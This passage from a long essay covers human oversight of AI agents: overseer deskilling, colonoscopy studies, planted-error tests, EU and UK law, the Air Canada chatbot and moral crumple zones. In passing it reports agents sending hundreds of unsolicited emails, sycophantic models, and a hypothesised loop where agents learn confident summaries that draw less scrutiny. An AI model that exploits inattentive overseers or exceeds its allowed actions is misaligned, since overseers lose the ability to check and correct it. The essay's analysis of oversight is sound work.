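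The forum's moderators replied that studying AI manipulation does not require experimenting on people who haven't consented. They had already helped more than a dozen research teams, and they considered OpenAI's study acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum. This reply is only partly convincing, because an archive can't show whether a particular person changes their mind after reading an AI's argument. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers and told them that some of their opponents might be AI, without saying which. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, which would have made the results less realistic, but the secret experiment led to no published results.

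Review can also be much quicker when little is at stake. After a brief check of how its agent handles data, the office could test the agent on old requests with names removed. The full committee could then review only trials in which the agent can refuse real requests. For a project like the AI Village, which keeps changing its goals, a committee could approve a year of trials at once, subject to fixed conditions. A limit of ten emails to strangers would have stopped the agents in November, with about 290 of the 300 emails unsent.

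## Keeping overseers able to judge

A rule that stops a trial at the third wrong refusal works only if the officer checking the refusals can recognise a wrong one. Most experiments described so far tested people's judgement over minutes or hours. An officer who oversees an agent for years, handling fewer and fewer requests without it, could gradually lose the ability to judge its work.

### The irony of automation

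The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. But skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After watching for a long time, the practised operator may be a novice again. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

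Operators also lose their knowledge of how a plant behaves, which they acquire mainly by running it and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Watching doesn't replace practice, because even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

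At the university, the agent would handle routine requests, and officers would handle those involving bereavements, floods and suspected forgeries. But officers learn to recognise unusual requests by seeing many routine ones. Bainbridge argued mostly from general findings about memory and attention, so it is unclear how far the irony applies to judging students' letters.

### Approvals that train the agent

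In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The agent gathers the evidence and weighs the options, so the overseer practises both less. The overseer also loses track of what the agent is doing and comes to rely on signs such as a fluent explanation.

They add that careless approvals could make the agent harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions, and may treat an approval as a sign of success. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training on those approvals would teach the model to write more such summaries, which would invite even less scrutiny. This could happen without any developer intending it.

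Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call this feedback loop "potential" and don't document a case of it in a working agent. Their closest evidence is that people prefer and trust models that are too quick to agree with them. The loop also requires developers to learn from overseers' approvals, and they note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI models. That shift would weaken the loop, but it would also give alert overseers less chance to correct the model.

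Careless approvals are poor training data. If overseers approve 97% of harmless actions and 86% of dangerous ones, roughly the rates Anthropic found among users and paid testers, a harmless action is only about 1.1 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one, so a developer would learn almost nothing about safety from the approvals.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before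 the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But besides adopting AI, the centres became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), cautioned that the heavier workload might explain the result.

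The results with the software switched on give some support to this doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Randomised trials suggest that such software adds about eight percentage points, so if only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the assisted rate should have been above 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors in those trials had also become less attentive without AI, which would have exaggerated the software's benefit. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination barely changed.

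Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
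|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate was almost the same after AI as before. But these doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the result is uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect almost as large as the Polish one.

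The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, published in 2026, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline, although there too it is hard to separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning.

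A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less carefully on a day without one, even while still able to search well. Retraining might not fix that lapse of attention. An officer who oversees an agent every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors, so a temporary effect could last as long as the job.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirmation. The review's main findings rest on nine studies, and only the Polish one examined retained skill. The Norwegian trial was not among the nine, although it had appeared before Sánchez searched the literature.

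### What programmers report

Most of the evidence about agents themselves comes from people's accounts of their own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite programmers who find supervising coding agents stultifying, as well as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither finding shows that these people became worse at spotting an agent's mistakes.

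One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed struggled to change a font size because an agent had written the surrounding code. Such difficulty is an obstacle to oversight, but it may come more from unfamiliar code than from lost skill, since a colleague's code is also hard to read. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

Dissanayake and colleagues did measure performance and found that experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but their study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

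### Whether people will adapt

People got used to search engines, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents are different because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The decline may still be modest and pass as people get used to agents. If agents change by making fewer mistakes, overseers will also have less to catch, even though rare mistakes are harder to notice.

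Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) made a stronger version of the objection in response to the Polish study, in a letter with the same title. They describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise one part of a task less and put the effort into another. A doctor who relies on software to spot growths, for example, might take more care to inspect the whole bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. In the same exchange of letters, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating.

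Whether reallocation is harmless therefore depends on which skill officers lose. They can safely stop counting days, because software can check the count. If they stop deciding difficult requests, they may lose their sense of when to make an exception to a rule, which is what they are there to supply. New officers can't adapt in this way, because they have no existing skill to reallocate. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper makes this point about call centres, where AI agents take over junior staff's work and people still handle the complicated exceptions. Her opinion is informed, but the article offers no measurements.

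Developers have already adapted, though not always in ways that improve oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers skimmed summaries for anything odd and trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and was reassured when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. They let agents run freely on prototypes, but sometimes read every line of code that other systems would depend on. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because nobody can inspect everything an agent does.

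### Overseers who do the work again

Some people who are asked to check an AI's work redo the work themselves. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had marking experience. Each group received two exercises, each with 41 student answers that a language model had marked. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

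Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some said they felt useless or bored. On reflection, they preferred to concentrate on answers given no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where an error might make a student fail. One participant, who looked for students the AI had marked too harshly, found the work more satisfying than the others did.

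Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to attend the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the plant to manual control. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Yet markers also stay in practice and form an independent view by re-marking papers, so an institution that prevents this to save time may remove the practice its overseers need. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the AI's errors each approach caught, so their workshops don't show whether selective checking is better or only more pleasant.

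### What an overseer needs

According to Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are met. The remedies that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi and others propose can be sorted by the condition they mainly help to meet.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The means to change or stop what the system does | Authority to refuse without penalty |
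| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a problem and deal with it | Recording one's own view first; unaided practice |
| Self-control | Command of one's own attention and actions | Rotation and breaks; planted errors to reveal lapses |
| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval |

All four are necessary, so success in one can't make up for failure in another. For example, an alert and knowledgeable officer is no use if the agent's letter goes out regardless of what the officer thinks.

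Formal power to refuse may not be enough either. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted by TechTarget, argues that nobody will stop an agent if they will be penalised for it. This is opinion too, but the bail research gives it some support, since judges facing re-election became more likely to follow advice to detain. At the university, the penalty could be as mild as ranking last in a monthly table of cases closed because an officer took the time to telephone a student.

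Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The teaching-video experts did this, yet they missed more than half of the planted errors and seldom revised their ratings even where the AI was right. Committing to a view early may therefore keep people's judgement independent but also make them less likely to correct their own mistakes. The method also takes time, because the officer must read the whole request before opening the draft, so it would suit refusals better than two-day extensions.

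Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift as unaided practice, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their examinations after its introduction. If AI did cause their decline, that much unaided work failed to prevent it. Practice may need feedback to be useful, as Bainbridge thought. An officer who decides a tenth of requests alone could get it by discussing those decisions with a colleague afterwards.

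Training people about AI does not always protect their judgement. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had received such training.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, before their attention fails. But whoever takes over needs time to catch up. The operators Bainbridge described came in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An officer who takes over a student's case halfway through needs similar time, and may not know that this student plays down problems.

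Planted errors are mistakes that an institution inserts into an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence about a reviewer's ability, but ten planted errors can separate a strong reviewer from a weak one fairly well. Someone who catches 90% of errors has a 7% chance of catching seven or fewer out of ten, and someone who catches 50% has a 5% chance of catching eight or more.

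The university would have to hold back the altered letters so that no student received one. It should also expect the results to overstate how well its officers normally catch errors, because planting errors makes them more common, and people look harder when errors are common. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Distrustful officers might overturn good decisions, so the office should also count how often that happens. Telling officers which errors they missed might help them catch more, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found more silent defects after seeing their earlier results.

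Choosing reviewers who do not gain from approval addresses the weakness of the Zurich experiment, in which a member of the research team checked the comments. This is harder when people oversee their own agents, because they want the task finished. At the university, somebody outside the student-support office could review a sample of refusals. That person would have no backlog to clear, but would know less about the students.

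### Watching the overseers

Several of these remedies involve collecting data about employees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose tracking how long people spend on each review, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance.

The measures can also stop working once people know about them. If the office expects at least two minutes per refusal, an officer can leave the letter open for that long without reading it. A low rate of disagreement could mean either that the officer is inattentive or that the agent is good. Planted errors are more informative because the right answer is known, but they amount to secret testing unless the office tells staff that such tests take place. The office could limit the harm by agreeing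 the measures with its staff and keeping individual results out of appraisals and pay. An officer who is afraid of losing their job has reason to refuse too much, which would improve the measured results even though the decisions got worse.

### What review costs

In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to Singapore's Business Times, the software executive Wei You Pan writes that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The figure comes from *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), an article by the consulting firm McKinsey. The article says this is "frequently" the share but gives no sample or method. The model's processing makes up most of the rest. Variable costs exclude the computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of total costs.

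Another McKinsey example suggests how much smaller oversight's share of the total cost is. Using an agent to register 2,500 new bank customers a year costs $10,000–15,000, and registering 5,000 costs $15,000–20,000. The second 2,500 add about $5,000, so variable costs are probably between a third and a half of the total for the first 2,500. If oversight were 70–75% of those variable costs, it would be roughly 23–38% of that total. This is only a rough estimate because it combines figures for two different tasks.

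A large share also doesn't prove that review is too expensive. If the price of running a model halved, oversight's share would rise even though reviewers cost no more. McKinsey estimates that the full cost of opening an account, including oversight by two to four teams of people, could still fall from $50–150 per customer to $10–30. Pan proposes that banks find out whether each human check catches serious problems or only adds delay, but accepts that some checks may be worth keeping for accountability.

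Suppose the student-support office receives 400 requests a week, and an officer takes 20 minutes to decide each one without the agent, or about 133 hours in total. With the agent, officers might decide 40 requests unaided to stay in practice, which takes about 13 hours, and spend ten minutes on each of 54 others, which takes nine hours. Even this generous oversight would take about 22 hours a week, 111 fewer than deciding every request without the agent.

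The university would run into difficulty if it cut its staff to match the smaller workload. Twenty-two hours is less than one full-time job, and a single officer would have nobody to rotate or compare decisions with and no cover when ill. If the agent failed in the week of the main deadlines, that officer would have 133 hours of work to do alone. The university would need to keep several people practised in the work and include their time in the price of the agent.

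## Legal duties to involve a person, and who answers for an agent

The law may require an institution to involve people in an agent's decisions, whatever their time costs. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for systems that produce one score or recommendation at a time, so they fit agents unevenly. The rules also don't fully settle who has to explain, apologise or pay when an agent gets something wrong.

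### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two articles on everyday oversight, which apply only to high-risk systems. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* gives examples of such systems, including CV screening, admissions scoring, student assessment and decisions on benefits. An agent that only handles extension requests probably falls outside these categories, so suppose the university also uses an agent to sort applications for admission.

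Article 14 is mainly about design. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
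- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Overseers must be able to do these things but don't have to do them in every case, so a person on the loop can be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

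The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The university would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It would also have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the agent, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it was using the agent in decisions about them. If it had reason to think the agent posed a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it would have to suspend the agent and inform the developer and the authorities.

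Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear when replacing an agent's model, which happens often, would count as a significant change.

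The Act suits agents in one respect, because its duties apply to a system in use and not to each decision, so nobody has to approve hundreds of small steps. But some of the five abilities assume that a person can inspect an output and set it aside. An admissions officer who could disregard a score can't disregard a rejection that the agent has already emailed. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that overseers of agents must look for unexpected patterns across many actions, and that setting an agenda in advance can help an institution comply.

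They also warn that a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system, and nobody knows whether writing a detailed agenda would count as such a modification. A deployer can also become the provider by using a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose. A university that told an off-the-shelf agent to rank applicants might then have to meet Article 14's design requirements itself, without being able to change the model.

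### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, people must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The limits are tighter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

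An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman named in the judgment as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't say how it had weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

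In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

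Based on the ruling, a student could argue that the agent's draft was the decision if officers send almost all of its refusals unchanged. The university could reply that the ruling concerned separate companies, whereas the university runs the agent itself and the student can ask it directly for an explanation. It is therefore unclear how far the ruling applies within one institution.

The court's approach suits a system that works in many steps, because the court looks for the step that determined the outcome and not just the last one. That step may be hard to find. Suppose the agent reads a letter, looks up earlier extensions, labels the request "repeat" and drafts a refusal under the rule for repeats. The label determines the outcome, and an officer who sees only the draft comes in too late to question it.

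Regulators enforce Article 22, sometimes with large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the authority found no human involvement in these decisions and that Uber had not properly told drivers the decisions were automated. The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber calls the fine disproportionate, plans to appeal, and says it ended the practices in 2021 and 2022.

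### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Institutions may now generally let a machine make significant decisions alone, provided that people can find out about the decision, respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Restrictions similar to the old ones still apply to decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

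A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, interprets this phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, a person should review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant facts, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks aren't enough, because no one is involved in the unchecked decisions. Designing the system doesn't count either, since it happens long before any particular decision.

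This is demanding, but it applies only to decisions, so an agent may take a hundred steps before a person reviews the result. If a person has set a rule and the software only applies it, the ICO regards the decision as the person's. Granting two days on every first request would probably count as such a rule. But if the agent refused a request after weighing the student's circumstances, the decision would not count as a person's, even if the head of student services had carefully written down what the agent should consider. An agenda written in advance might therefore help satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act without counting as human involvement under the ICO's draft.

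The UK rules also place tight limits on the agent deciding a request alone when it includes a doctor's note, because the note contains health data. A letter that mentions only a grandmother's death may contain no sensitive data about the student, and the agent could then refuse the request without an officer, as long as the student could challenge the refusal afterwards. This division is odd because most arguments for reserving decisions for people would give priority to the bereavement.

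The ICO has said little so far about agents specifically. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the ICO began collecting evidence on them in October 2026 and warned that an agent's autonomy doesn't excuse poor compliance. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* predicts that the ICO will issue a code, which courts must take into account, no earlier than 2027.

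### Singapore's voluntary guidance

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises institutions to limit an agent's tools and access before using it, to name the people responsible for it, and to require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns about automation bias and advises institutions to check whether their human oversight works.

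The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks, has guidelines on AI risk and a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. According to Wei You Pan's letter to The Business Times, the guidelines say that controls should be in proportion to the risk, and the framework covers how banks authorise an agent's actions, record them and refer them to people. Breaching MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS can take a breach into account when it judges how risky a bank is. Banks therefore have a stronger reason to comply than most institutions have to follow the general framework.

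Of these rules, Singapore's suit agents best because they tie approval to kinds of action. A bank can let an agent assemble documents by itself but require approval before it sends a large sum to a new recipient. But the general framework is not legally binding, and it gives customers no right to a human review. The approval points also need updating as agents take on new tasks. When Pan asked a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's permissions immediately if circumstances changed, the banker said the question was difficult and needed more analysis.

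### Green's case against oversight duties

Ben Green argues that legal duties of this kind can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, insist that people keep their discretion, or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to algorithms' bad advice and override their good advice. Second, the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and for agencies and vendors to escape responsibility when the systems do harm.

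Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead.

One reply is that the law has become more demanding. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", Article 26 requires that they have competence, authority and support, and the ICO's draft rejects token involvement. These provisions address the complaint that reviewers are rubber stamps better than the complaint about their ability. An attentive, well-trained reviewer could meet all of the ICO's criteria and still miss half of the errors. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

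In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions to account for this, for example by having people decide together and limiting how long they serve. This might reduce individual lapses, but it needs testing, because group decisions don't help much if everyone reads the same misleading summary.

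A third reply is that oversight duties do more than prevent errors. They also give a refused student someone who can hear an objection and change the result, which matters to anyone who believes in a moral right to a human decision. Green's evidence doesn't refute this reason for oversight, but a reviewer who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one is little help to that student, so the test matters to the student too.

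The most practical objection is delay. While an agency gathers proof, its staff continue to make untested decisions, which may be worse than the algorithm's. This objection has some force against the requirement to justify the algorithm, but less against the requirement to test oversight, because that test can be quick. Showing that an agent rarely errs on bereavement requests could take 15 years of cases. To test its officers, the university could instead plant 50 wrong refusals among 200 old requests. At ten minutes each, officers would need about 33 hours to review them. If they caught 45 of the 50, the university could be fairly confident that they catch between 79% and 96% of such errors under test conditions. The rate in ordinary work would probably be lower, but a poor test result would be enough to reject the arrangement.

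### The Air Canada chatbot

A duty to involve a person doesn't settle who must compensate for a loss. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline said it didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

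In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed customers a duty of care, that the information was wrong and carelessly given, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

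The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. But the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent that the airline has authorised to grant refunds. No employee had approved the chatbot's message, and the tribunal didn't need such approval to hold the airline responsible.

The ruling against Air Canada depends on fault. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. The ruling also covers only people who lose something by relying on wrong information, so a student unfairly refused by an agent would need other grounds, such as a university appeal.

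### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

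One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish points out that automation had shaped the pilots' errors, which were the focus of much of the public discussion. It had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency. Bainbridge had warned about the same situation in industrial plants.

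A person in this position may also have made a real mistake. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. American crash investigators gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation brings. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

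Elish's concept explains why blame tends to fall on the operator, but it doesn't by itself determine how much the operator deserves. It is therefore more useful as a warning to investigators than as a defence for the operator.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being to blame. A person is answerable if they owe an explanation to someone with standing to demand one, such as a student whom the agent refused. The person who set the agent's agenda may justify the result by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but showing that they couldn't reasonably have known better. They may also show that the harm lay outside their role or that the agent didn't cause it, or they may have to apologise. Blame is appropriate only if they have no adequate justification or excuse.

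This answerability is strict, meaning it doesn't depend on fault. Suppose the student-support agent replies to a request about a group project and copies in the whole group, revealing one student's illness. The head of student services had written a sensible agenda, tested it and read the logs, and nothing like this had happened before. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that the head has nothing to answer for, because people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from their co-author Maximilian Kiener. The head had no chance to stop this email, but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against revealing private information. That chance is enough to make the head answerable, even though the head used it well.

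Baum and colleagues hold that when several people are answerable for the same harm, each owes a full account, so none of them can avoid giving one by pointing to somebody else. Even if the developer explains why the agent copied in the group, the head still has to explain in full why the agent could email groups at all.

The account leaves compensation to the law, so the student may get an explanation but no money. An institution could also turn explanations into form letters. Baum and colleagues have not yet extended the account to institutions.

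### The employee who clicked "approve"

Suppose an officer in their third week on the job approves a draft refusal to a student who wrote "we lost my gran". It is the sixtieth draft the officer has reviewed that day. The screen shows the agent's summary, "no evidence attached", but not the student's letter. The student fails the module and complains.

| Approach | What follows for the officer | Who else is responsible |
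|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the agent were high-risk | Article 26 places no duty on the officer personally | The university, for choosing and supporting its overseers; the developer, for the design |
| Data protection law | The click may not count as human involvement | The university, which decides how to use the student's data |
| The reasoning in *Moffatt* | The click wouldn't move responsibility away from the university | The university, for what its systems tell students |
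| Moral crumple zone | The officer is likely to get more blame than their control justifies | Whoever set the workload and designed the screen |
| Strict answerability | The officer owes an account only of what their role let them prevent, and may have a good excuse | The head and the developer, each in full |

The university can't clear itself under any of these approaches by pointing to the officer's click. The click could even be evidence against the university under data protection law, if it shows that the university relied on human involvement that wasn't meaningful.

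The approaches differ more in how they treat the officer. The legal rules mostly don't address officers as individuals, which protects them from claims by the student but not from their own employer. Strict answerability requires the officer to explain themselves, which in a workplace can feel like the start of a disciplinary case. But what they must explain depends on the precautions they could have taken. In their third week, the officer could perhaps have asked to see the letter, but they couldn't have changed the screen or hired a colleague.

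The answer would be different for an experienced officer who had ten drafts that day and could open each letter with one click, but didn't bother. That officer had the time and the means to prevent the harm, so blaming them wouldn't make them a crumple zone. To tell the two officers apart, the university needs to record not just a name and a time, but also what the screen showed, how many drafts were waiting and whether the officer had the authority to refuse.

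## Why applying a rule takes interpretation, and what changes when an agent does it

An officer who does open the student's letter still has to decide whether the university's rule covers it. Suppose the rule gives ten extra days after the death of "close family", and a student writes that the neighbour who raised her has died. The neighbour was neither her relative nor her legal guardian. The student doesn't qualify under the dictionary meaning of "family", but anyone who asks why the university has the rule will hesitate to refuse her. Philosophers have long disagreed about how people settle such cases, and their arguments help to show what an institution delegates when an agent settles them.

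### Why a rule can't apply itself

Aristotle explained in *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws must be general, but human affairs are too varied for a general rule to fit every case. When a case arises that the lawgiver overlooked, it should be decided as the lawgiver would have decided it if present and aware of the facts. Aristotle called this correction equity and compared it to the lead strip that builders on Lesbos used for measuring, which bent to the shape of each stone. He added that an equitable person accepts less than their due even with the law on their side.

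In the student's case, equity means asking what the head of student services would have written if someone had mentioned a neighbour like hers. The head would probably have included the neighbour, but may have chosen the word "family" deliberately, so that officers wouldn't have to assess how close every friendship was. Judging which is more likely takes what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in particular circumstances. He thought people acquired it through experience, which is why young people can excel at geometry and still lack it.

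Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) argues that writing more rules wouldn't help. Kant defined judgement as the capacity to "distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). If this always required a second rule, applying that rule would require a third, and so on without end. If the university added that "close family" includes anyone who raised the student, an officer would still have to decide whether the neighbour raised her if she slept at her mother's flat but ate and did her homework next door.

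Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly, because they lack either talent or practice on real cases. Examples sharpen judgement, though he warned that people who rely on them may start to use rules as formulas.

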